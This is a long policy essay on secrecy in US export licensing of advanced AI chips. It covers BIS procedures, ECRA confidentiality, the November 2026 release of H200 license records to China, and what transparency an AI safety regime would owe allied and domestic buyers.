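# Secrecy in Export Licensing and the Transparency an AI Safety Regime Needs

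## How export licensing works and how a safety regime differs

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item, software or technology abroad, or to release it to a foreign person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports that have both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and publishes its rules as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

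Officials make most licensing decisions in confidence. Suppose an American chipmaker agrees to sell ten thousand AI processors to a cloud company abroad, applies for a license, and is refused months later. The refusal letter cites the legal provisions but omits the facts behind the decision because officials judge them too sensitive to share. The chipmaker cannot tell whether the problem was the chip, the customer, or an intelligence report about one of the customer's investors, and the customer knows even less. AI developers can face a similar situation. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two of its models after a government order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that officials had withheld the order's text and reasons from the public.

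There is a fair case for secrecy when licensing sales to a military rival. The case is less clear for a safety regime, meaning rules that aim to prevent AI from causing grave harm whoever holds it, and that therefore bind domestic and allied buyers too. Under such rules, a hospital in Toronto or a university in Ohio might need a license for a large order of chips or for access to a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached). Would those buyers be entitled to read the criteria in advance, hear the reasons for a refusal, and have it independently reviewed, and could export-control law provide any of these protections?

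### One chip application from start to finish

The chipmaker first has to find out whether it needs a license, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Controlled items carry an Export Control Classification Number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers built around them. An exporter who is unsure of the number can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 calendar days to answer under *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the part that governs applications.

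The next factor is destination, and the rules for it change often. In November 2026 BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Two data centers in the same Malaysian industrial park can therefore face different rules for the same chip.

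A license requirement only obliges the exporter to ask. How BIS will treat the request depends on its licensing policy, the published stance it takes toward a class of applications. For Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents, the policy toward China was a presumption of denial until January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review. To qualify, an applicant must certify, among other things, that:

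- its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- American orders will suffer no delay;
- the Chinese customer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' performance before they leave.

A firm that certifies all of this qualifies only for a review, in which BIS and the other agencies may approve or deny the license.

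Whether an export needs a license can depend on the customer as well as the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a public Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a license. According to a BIS notice, a party can be added if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Each entry has its own license requirement and its own review policy, most commonly a presumption of denial, according to BIS guidance.

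Under federal regulations (15 C.F.R. § 734.13), a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rule treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chipmaker may therefore need a license before it shows certain design files to a foreign engineer it has just hired in Texas. The definition does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that machines run.

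If the chipmaker does need a license, it applies to BIS. The government has 90 days from when BIS registers the application in its electronic system to decide it or send it to the President. BIS looks at the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days, it must ask for missing information, approve the application, announce an intent to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments. Defense is concerned mainly with national security and regional stability, Energy with nuclear proliferation, and State with a longer list that includes missiles, terrorism, crime control and sanctions.

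Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must supply a statement of reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind it. If it fails to do so in time, the rules count it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the application goes up a ladder of committees:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
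| BIS makes its first review and refers the case | 9 | 9 |
| Defense, Energy and State send recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes, with the Secretary of Commerce as chair | 11 | 85 |
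| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

An objection needs the backing of a more senior official as it moves up. At the Advisory Committee, that official must hold a Senate-confirmed post, and above that, it must be the head of the department. The applicant's only chance to take part is to give information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* calls the first step in resolving disputes. For the higher steps, the regulations require the chair to inform the agencies of the result but do not provide for the applicant to appear.

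The steps take up exactly the 90 days allowed, but the count pauses while an applicant answers questions or negotiates changes, while officials check the foreign recipient, or while the US government seeks assurances from another government. The reviewers also do not always work from the same information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that BIS spread relevant information across several classified and unclassified systems and did not give the other departments ready access to all of it.

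An application can end in approval, denial or "return without action". Many approvals come with conditions on how the buyer may use the item. Officials at the other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. BIS returns an application without action, closing the file without ruling on the merits, if the export needs no license or if the application has a defect that BIS could not get corrected. If there is a defect, BIS must identify it in the notice, and a new filing starts a new review period.

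Denials follow a fuller procedure. Within five days of deciding, BIS must send a notice of intent to deny that gives the legal basis, names an official the applicant can talk to, lists any changes that might lead to approval, and explains how to appeal. The notice must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as US national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. Where another department asked for the denial, its statement of reasons is already in the government's file when the notice goes out, and the dispute is over how much of that statement the applicant may see.

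BIS must explain its reasons when it intends to deny an application, but an application that it neither grants nor denies can wait indefinitely without an explanation. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey run in early 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, includes several reports of such waits. Respondents said that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage while licensing staff waited for policy guidance from BIS leadership, and some had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS to find out where their applications stood.

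Sources differ on how common long waits are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 62 days across roughly 30,500 applications that the bureau processed in the calendar year. In the CSIS survey, 56 percent of firms reported that their own average was above 180 days. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026), a survey for the US-China Business Council, found that 31 percent of companies had licenses pending for one to two years.

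Both surveys rest on 31 companies, reached through trade groups with an interest in faster licensing, and CSIS warns that firms with grievances were more likely to reply. The official average covers every kind of product but only applications that BIS has finished, so it leaves out those still waiting. The two sets of figures are compatible if most applications move at a tolerable pace and a minority, disproportionately involving semiconductors and China, barely move. Allied buyers also wait, though not as long. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports industry data showing that chip licenses for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

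### Who may have it, and whether it is safe

ECRA's statement of policy calls for restricting exports when they would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, or when restricting them would significantly further US foreign policy. More specific aims include preserving American military superiority and keeping items from being used in weapons programs or terrorism. Officials decide in each case whether a given recipient should have the item. GAO observes that the government might let an ally buy an item it withholds from an adversary.

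Under a safety regime, regulators judge whether an item or activity is safe enough, whoever has it. The H200 rule illustrates how export licensing differs. It requires that the chip already be commercially available in the United States, its cap on shipments protects American supply, and its laboratory test confirms how fast the chip runs. An American company that exports nothing could train whatever it liked on a warehouse full of H200s without meeting any of these conditions. A safety regulator would start with that warehouse and examine what the company was training, how well it guarded the resulting model and what the model could do.

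Export licensing and a safety regime overlap in places. ECRA's listed purposes include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, which a safety regime would also try to prevent, and a safety regulator could hardly ignore a buyer's criminal record. But the two typically rely on different evidence, which affects how much secrecy they need. Officials may rely on an informant or an intercepted message to judge a foreign buyer. To judge whether a data center has weak security or a model gives hackers too much help, they would rely largely on facts about the applicant's own building or product, which they can usually discuss with the applicant without exposing a source. Publishing those facts is riskier, because a description of the weakness could help an attacker.

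The argument for building a safety regime on export control anyway is practical. Chips are physical goods that officials can count and trace, the licensing system for them exists, and BIS can punish people who evade it. Its annual report records about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties and 162 indictments in 2025, along with 1,840 checks on end users in 73 countries over the fiscal year. It also lists a 2026 prosecution of three people accused of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The November 2026 rule goes beyond sales and covers data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Congress has given no agency comparable powers over AI safety itself. The law firm HSF Kramer sees this as the reason oversight of frontier models is growing out of existing legal authorities and informal coordination. Just Security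 suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only one-off private orders to use.

These enforcement totals cover smuggled firearms and aircraft parts as well as chips, and a $2.5 billion diversion scheme is evidence that goods get past the controls as much as that officials catch violators. Staffing is another worry. GAO counted 217 positions in the part of BIS that handles licensing in 2013 and 218 in 2024, and licensing domestic buyers would add applicants who never file today. A regime for models would also have less to build on than one for chips, because the November rule abolished the classification that BIS had created in January 2025 for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

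### Four kinds of transparency

ECRA's policy statement requires an export control system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely", and 71 percent of the firms in the CSIS survey complained of a lack of transparency. "Transparency" covers several things that help different people.

Published criteria are standards for approval or refusal that an applicant can read before applying. They help a company decide whether a deal is worth pursuing. A statement of reasons explains the decision on a particular application, so the applicant can fix the problem or dispute it. Independent review means that someone outside the deciding agencies, such as a court, checks the decision. The escalation process from the Operating Committee to the President is not independent, because the departments that made the original recommendations take part in it, and courts have little power to review BIS licensing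 decisions.

Lastly, reporting lets legislators or the public judge how the system as a whole operates, though reports to legislators need not be public. A 2025 law requires BIS to report annually to congressional committees on certain license applications that involve listed parties (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*). The reports list the applicant, recipient, item, value and outcome, but according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), they are exempt from public disclosure.

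The H200 case shows that licensing can be transparent in some of these ways but not in others. From January 2026 anyone could read the criteria, but the public had no official list of who had received a license. On November 19 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under ECRA to release records that the law normally protects. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. The tables list buyers and quantities, including 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and mark the sales as approved but not shipped, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes. A chipmaker whose application had failed could now compare the criteria with its rivals'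 results, but it still might not know why BIS had turned it down or have anyone outside the government to ask. BIS could also give that chipmaker a full explanation in private under criteria it had never published, or a judge could read the whole file in private and uphold the refusal, without the company's competitors or the public learning anything.

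## What export licensing keeps confidential, and why

Chipmakers could compare one another's licenses in November 2026 only because a congressional committee published them. Under section 1761(h) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)), the Commerce Department must keep such records from the public.

### The confidentiality clause

Officials may withhold information they obtain under ECRA only as far as a statute permits. That sounds like a rule of openness, but the exception to it takes in most of what BIS holds. Commerce must withhold information that anyone submits, or that the government obtains, in connection with a license application, a recordkeeping or reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or "other operations" under the law. The examples in the text are:

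- the application and the license themselves;
- requests for an official classification or an advisory opinion, and the replies;
- licensing decisions and information about them;
- information or evidence from investigations;
- information obtained or furnished in connection with an international agreement, treaty or other obligation.

The clause protects a secret chip design and the outcome of a routine application equally, and neither has to be classified. It gives BIS no reason to hide the standards it writes for applicants in general, because nobody submitted them and BIS did not obtain them from anyone. The clause also seems to restrain the government and not the license holder. In May 2026 the computer maker Lenovo confirmed that it was one of the companies approved to sell H200s in China under Nvidia's license (Quartz, 2026).

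The clause also blocks requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to exemptions. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. According to a Department of Justice guide, that statute must either leave officials no discretion about withholding, or give particular criteria for withholding or refer to particular types of matter. ECRA cites the exemption by section number, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce release information after determining that release is in the national interest. According to an appeals court opinion on Justia, a statute fails the no-discretion test if it leaves any decision to the agency. ECRA fits more comfortably under the other test, since it lists the types of record it covers. Under either test, a journalist who asks for Nvidia's licenses gets them only if the Secretary chooses to release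 them. The clause does not define the national interest, set a deadline for considering it, or give the journalist or Nvidia a hearing.

Congress has much better access. If the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for licensing information, Commerce must supply it, so the minority party can get the records without the majority's consent. But no committee, subcommittee or member may disclose information submitted in confidence "unless the full committee determines" that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. GAO can also see the records, but its staff may disclose confidential submissions, or anything that identifies an individual, only to Congress.

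### Trade secrets

The commercial argument for secrecy is that confidentiality encourages full and honest applications. To judge a sale, BIS needs to know the customer, the quantity, the value and often technical details. A competitor could use those facts to win the customer or undercut the price. On this view, applicants who expected publication would volunteer less, or would rearrange their business so that they needed no license.

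Commerce reasoned this way under the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor. In a dispute described in another court opinion on Justia, it refused to identify license holders. Its general counsel explained that the department had promised confidentiality when it collected the information, and that the names, combined with other available facts, could reveal competitively significant information. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* likewise treated the old clause as protecting confidential trade information, but concluded that Commerce could still share that information with law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

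The case for confidentiality is strong for prices and technical specifications, and for names attached to quantities while a deal is open. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). If AMD had seen that application in December, it would have known how much computing power Tencent wanted and could have tailored its own offer. A year or two after delivery, the same figure would be far less useful to a competitor. These concerns apply equally to domestic buyers, who also have prices and expansion plans to protect.

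Disclosing totals, processing times or the rule that BIS applied is unlikely to help competitors poach an exporter's customers. According to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), the 2024 caseload was over 45,000 applications, worth more than $500 billion. BIS's own figure for calendar 2025 was about 30,500. If the two counts used the same method, they show that the caseload fell by about a third in a year, without identifying any customer.

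In a small market, even totals reveal some information. The November records cover two suppliers, Nvidia and AMD, and either could subtract its own approvals from a published total to find the other's. BIS could avoid this by combining chip categories or delaying publication. Another confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code, 50 U.S.C. 4588, expressly provides for publishing anonymized data when disclosure serves national security. ECRA has no such wording, but the Secretary's power to release information in the national interest seems broad enough to allow the same.

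Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could ship H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the sales. Under that arrangement, keeping prices and quantities secret would also conceal how much the government earned from its own licensing decisions, which is not Nvidia's trade secret.

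### Intelligence sources

A buyer who learns what the government knows can often work out how it knows, and the source may then stop providing information or come to harm. For this reason, ECRA limits sharing even inside the government. Officials must pass relevant information to the agencies that enforce export controls, but only as far as protecting sources and methods allows.

That is a good reason to withhold the evidence. It can also be a reason to withhold the explanation, since a refusal that mentions a link to a missile program may expose whoever reported the link. The case for hiding the outcome is weaker. BIS tells the chipmaker that it has refused, and the chipmaker will normally tell its customer, so the party with the strongest motive to find the source already knows about the refusal. Publishing the refusal would also alert the customer's associates, who might destroy records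 or switch to another front company, and that risk justifies delaying publication during an investigation.

Protecting intelligence sources and methods is a different reason for secrecy than protecting prices, and publishing totals rarely endangers sources or methods. Section 1765 of ECRA, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires a report to Congress in unclassified form and allows a classified annex. Concern for sources also cannot explain why Commerce keeps an ordinary application secret when nobody has consulted intelligence about it. The related worry that published thresholds invite evasion applies to the licensing criteria rather than to individual case files.

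### Relations with other governments

Licensing officials sometimes need a foreign government's assurance about a buyer, or its help in checking where the goods went. Some governments cooperate only in confidence, and might cooperate less if the United States published what they shared. Publicly refusing a prominent foreign company can also harm talks on unrelated subjects. ECRA directly addresses the first concern by protecting information exchanged in connection with international agreements.

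Confidentiality is necessary, but it need not be permanent. Under 10 U.S.C. 130c, a foreign government can ask the United States to keep sensitive information it provides confidential. A US official then sets a date when protection under that provision ends, and can extend it if the foreign government asks again. A similar arrangement for export licensing would protect a government's assurances about a buyer while letting historians, and perhaps the buyer, read them eventually. It would not require BIS to hide how many licenses it granted for that country.

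The worry about souring other talks is harder to limit, because officials could use it to justify hiding almost anything. In July 2026 Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Commerce had held off on adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, even though officials had flagged all of them as national security risks. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the president of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the committee that it was important to enforce the existing list.

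BIS is allowed but not required to list a company that meets the published test, so holding back was probably lawful. But if the account is right, officials decided more than 100 cases on a consideration that is not in the test. Negotiators may have good reason to keep an offer private for some weeks, but that is not a reason to conceal the rule officials are applying, because companies on both sides of the Pacific have to plan around it. Negotiation may also be no reason for secrecy about a sale to a university in Ohio, which may not involve a foreign government.

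### The annual report to Congress

Under the 2018 rules, Congress saw licensing records only on request. U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), signed on August 19 as Public Law 119-34, makes some of this disclosure automatic through annual reports to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. Akin Gump points out that the law gave the committees no access they lacked before.

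The report covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and are on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a second BIS list of parties with military ties. It therefore omits any sale to a hospital in Canada, and any approval for a Chinese company that is only on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies.

BIS must give the date of each application but not the date of the decision, so the committees cannot calculate waiting times from the required entries. They will see whether BIS refused an application but not why. The report must also give the date, place and result of each end-use check, an inspection to confirm that a buyer is using the goods as promised. BIS must leave out anything that may jeopardize an ongoing investigation.

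The exemption from public disclosure does not cover aggregate statistics, which fits the view that totals seldom harm anyone, but the law does not require BIS or the committees to publish them. The wording also leaves unclear whether the limit on what committees may publish applies to the annual report. The exemption cites section 1761(h)(1), on disclosure to the public, but that limit is in section 1761(h)(2), which covers information that Commerce provides at the request of a chair or senior minority member. Commerce sends the annual report without a request. Akin Gump assumes that the full-committee test applies anyway, and a court might well agree, but a committee that wanted to publish could argue otherwise.

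The day after the signing, the law firm Troutman warned its clients that members of Congress or their staff might disclose the information they received. Suppliers could object if they learned that their parts were going to restricted buyers, even lawfully, and banks might increase their scrutiny. Values on license applications can be misleading, and the companies would probably have no chance to explain them. The firm suggested that some exporters might move work offshore or otherwise take their products out of BIS's jurisdiction. It also conceded that the law covers only a tiny proportion of applications.

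Most of these harms are reputational, unlike the loss of a trade secret, and a legislature might reasonably decide that a company selling to a military end user should have to answer hard questions about the sale. The argument about missing context is stronger, because a table showing only names and dollar amounts can make a cautious decision look reckless.

The first report was due by August 19, 2026, subject to the availability of funds. It is unclear whether BIS delivered it on time, and outsiders may have no way to tell, since the law does not require BIS to announce delivery. The chip records released in November do not show whether BIS met the deadline, because BIS had dated them May 11, three months earlier.

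### The release of November 19, 2026

Congress had been asking about H200 licenses for almost a year by then. Soon after the president's December announcement, lawmakers asked Commerce in a letter to disclose any approvals, according to the South China Morning Post. They also wanted a briefing before approvals went out, with an assessment of the chips' military potential and allies' reactions. In February an enforcement official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By July, Kessler said, Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status. The public did not see the records for at least another four months.

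The legal basis for releasing the documents is less clear than the House Foreign Affairs Committee made it sound. According to its press release, which does not mention a vote, Chairman Brian Mast "exercised his authorities" under ECRA. A chairman can request licensing records alone, but only the full committee can decide to publish confidential ones, and it must first determine that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. Inquisitr reports that committee members voted that day to make the documents public, while J News Network describes the release as Mast's own act. The release followed the statute if the committee voted and made the required finding. If Mast decided alone, he exceeded the power the statute gives him, at least for the companies' applications, which they almost certainly submitted in confidence.

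BIS approved the sale of about 879,000 AI chips to China, about a quarter of the number that companies asked to sell there between December 2025 and May 2026. J News Network reports that the approvals covered 21 applications. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) called the release of these licensing figures unusual, and the committee called it the most detailed in ECRA's history.

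The responses to the release were mostly about whether the licensing had been proper. Commerce said its approach was based on the rule it published in January, with added security requirements for applicants. A BIS spokesperson added that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies had taken part in the decisions. Nvidia said the review took more than six months and ended in strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complied with US export control law. In the statements that Inquisitr quotes, neither company complained of losing a trade secret.

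That silence is weak evidence that the release did no commercial harm. Nvidia's shares closed 3.3 percent lower that day and AMD's 7.7 percent lower, but the Nasdaq index also fell 2.2 percent, and both companies faced wider political trouble over China. A lost order might take months to show. Competitors who read the news also already knew some of the buyers' names, though not the quantities. In May, Quartz had relayed a Reuters report that named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com as approved buyers and gave a limit of 75,000 chips per company. In July, Reuters added a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

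The other two arguments also explain little of the secrecy in this case. News accounts of the records describe applications, buyers, quantities and outcomes, none of which reveals an informant. As for diplomacy, Beijing was holding up purchases of the chips in May, and it presumably knew which of its companies wanted them. Secrecy kept the details mainly from Americans outside the government and from buyers in allied countries.

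Once the quantities were public, people could check how the reported limit had worked. Nvidia asked to sell Tencent 445,000 chips and was approved for 75,000. But AMD had approval to sell another 75,000 to a Tencent subsidiary, so the Tencent group could buy 150,000. According to the tables described by EconoTimes, ByteDance reached the same total through an AMD approval for a subsidiary. The limit evidently did not hold each corporate group to 75,000. BIS may have intended that, but before the release nobody outside the government and the companies could have asked whether it did.

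Readers could also compare the buyers with the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on it, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted any serious national security review. But according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Troutman had warned about this kind of missing context, and BIS could supply it by publishing the date of each decision.

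The committee also raised the risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the stated buyer. It said every Nvidia and AMD application rated that risk as low, although several of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported earlier in November that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said "if BIS approved" sales to them, so their appearance in applications does not prove that BIS licensed them, but it gives the public grounds to ask how anyone had checked the ratings. In December, the committee and the House select committee on China published the record of an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that covered diversion. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) counts 138 answers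 of "I do not recall" in the record's 253 pages.

The overall approval rate was also new, and people drew opposite conclusions from it. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the rate, one chip in four, as a sign that BIS was not approving everything it received. Meeks thought the agency had approved licenses "with little scrutiny". The totals don't show who was right, because BIS might have refused the other 2.6 million chips after careful study, cut every large order to a fixed limit, or left some applications waiting. Readers would need the reasons for each decision to tell these possibilities apart.

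They would also need shipping records to know how many chips reached China. When BIS compiled the tables in May, it marked the approved sales as not yet shipped, and in July Kessler described shipments as "very few". Export filings with the government could provide the number, but trade rules reprinted by CustomsMobile exempt those too from public disclosure unless the Secretary decides otherwise. The best public clue came from Nvidia's accounts. Two days before the release, the company said that sales of H200s and related chips in China had brought in $2.4 billion in one quarter.

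## What foreign, allied and domestic buyers are owed

When BIS refuses to let a Chinese military supplier buy American chips, it loses little by leaving that buyer in the dark, because it wants nothing further from it. A safety regime would put the same procedure in front of hospitals, universities and cloud companies whose cooperation the government does want. The argument that it owes those buyers more has four steps:

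1. A safety regime works mainly by getting lawful buyers to comply.
2. Buyers can comply only with standards they know.
3. A government that places a serious burden on someone owes that person an explanation and a chance to answer.
4. Therefore, secrecy that is tolerable toward an adversary's military supplier is not tolerable toward allied or domestic buyers.

The chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is a real test case for this because it extended a license requirement to countries on good terms with Washington, including Thailand, a US treaty ally, and Singapore, a close defense partner.

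### The choice of five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security writes in the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". Those are different tests, since a risk can be above normal and still be acceptable. Neither passage defines a normal risk. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. The rule also doesn't establish how much of the problem new licenses would solve that better enforcement of the old rules would not. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

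Some possible evidence is public. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is under investigation over suspected diversion of chips to China, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. BIS does not cite the case as a reason for the rule.

Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports 2025 statistics showing only 1 percent of the chips in use there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that most of the chips never enter the country, because sellers record the sale in Singapore and ship straight to the final destination. Without that explanation, the gap could look like smuggling on a huge scale. If BIS relied on figures like these, Singapore would need to know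 that before it could correct a misreading.

It is also unclear who could explain the choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Anyone who wants to challenge the reasoning must send comments to BIS, even though it has publicly said that the reasoning came from elsewhere.

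Those comments are due by January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Johnson reports that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for skipping the usual advance notice and comment. Commerce had a decent reason to move fast, since buyers with two months' warning could have stocked up on chips, but that does not explain why BIS released so little of its evidence on the day the rule came out.

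### Getting lawful buyers to comply

A skeptic might reject the first step, arguing that chip controls work at the point of sale. Only a few companies design the chips, and if they refuse to ship, the buyer's attitude hardly matters.

That is true of a refusal, but after an approval the chips run for years in a building that American officials seldom visit, and the operator decides what happens there. The other half of the November rule relies heavily on operators. It requires a license for chips going to any data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200s would reach it. An operator that takes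 on such customers after the chips arrive must get a license even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS will often learn of this only if the operator investigates who owns its customers and reports what it finds.

BIS also needs help from foreign governments. In June 2025 Singapore let BIS inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed. The day after the US announced the new rule, Wong offered to help with further checks, but noted that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. A safety regime would depend even more on this kind of help, because weak security or a dangerous training run is harder to detect from outside than missing goods.

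Buyers who distrust the system may also leave it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that after the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against overreliance on certain models and said that having only one option is never a good idea. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that when access can vanish overnight, foreign governments learn to treat American AI as a risk. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a model the next day and promoted its borderless access.

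The evidence that buyers actually left is weaker than the essay suggests. Z.ai almost certainly didn't build its model in a day, though it may have written the advertising that quickly. Chinese models with downloadable weights had been gaining since late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, and Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves stress how cheap these models are. As for chips, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country comes close enough to the US in chip production or data center construction to make the administration reconsider. A Singapore data center may therefore tolerate a good deal of secrecy because it has no comparable supplier to turn to, while a Canadian bank using an American model can switch to one that it runs itself.

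### Knowing the standard

Buyers may not know what a rule requires even after it is published. On November 18, the day before this rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and what services data centers could provide to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements.

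Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition under which chips that American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. He would not accept a similar limit on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS's summary of the rule contains no such condition. Anwar may have been describing a term from separate negotiations, or he may have misunderstood the rule, and a Malaysian operator could not have known which.

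Some of this confusion is normal for a new regulation, and a 132-page public document with a numerical threshold is hardly secret law. More seriously, operators may have followed BIS's earlier advice and still be in legal trouble. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access.

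Buyers can also know when they need a license without knowing whether they will get one. BIS promises case-by-case review for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Its overview of the five-country requirement gives no review policy, so a Thai university has to search the amended regulations to find out whether BIS favors approval or denial. When Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler of BIS on November 17, they discussed their shared interest in what Tham's report calls "consistent and clear rules".

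Clear rules also help front companies that pose as friendly buyers, because a front that can read the criteria knows which papers to forge. This is a difficulty for the second step, and the record in Southeast Asia supports the concern to some extent. Megaspeed received an official US inspection in 2025 and was still under suspicion more than a year later. In late November 2026 BIS put seven entities in the region on the Entity List. According to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026), one was Speedmatrix, which AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) identifies as Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate.

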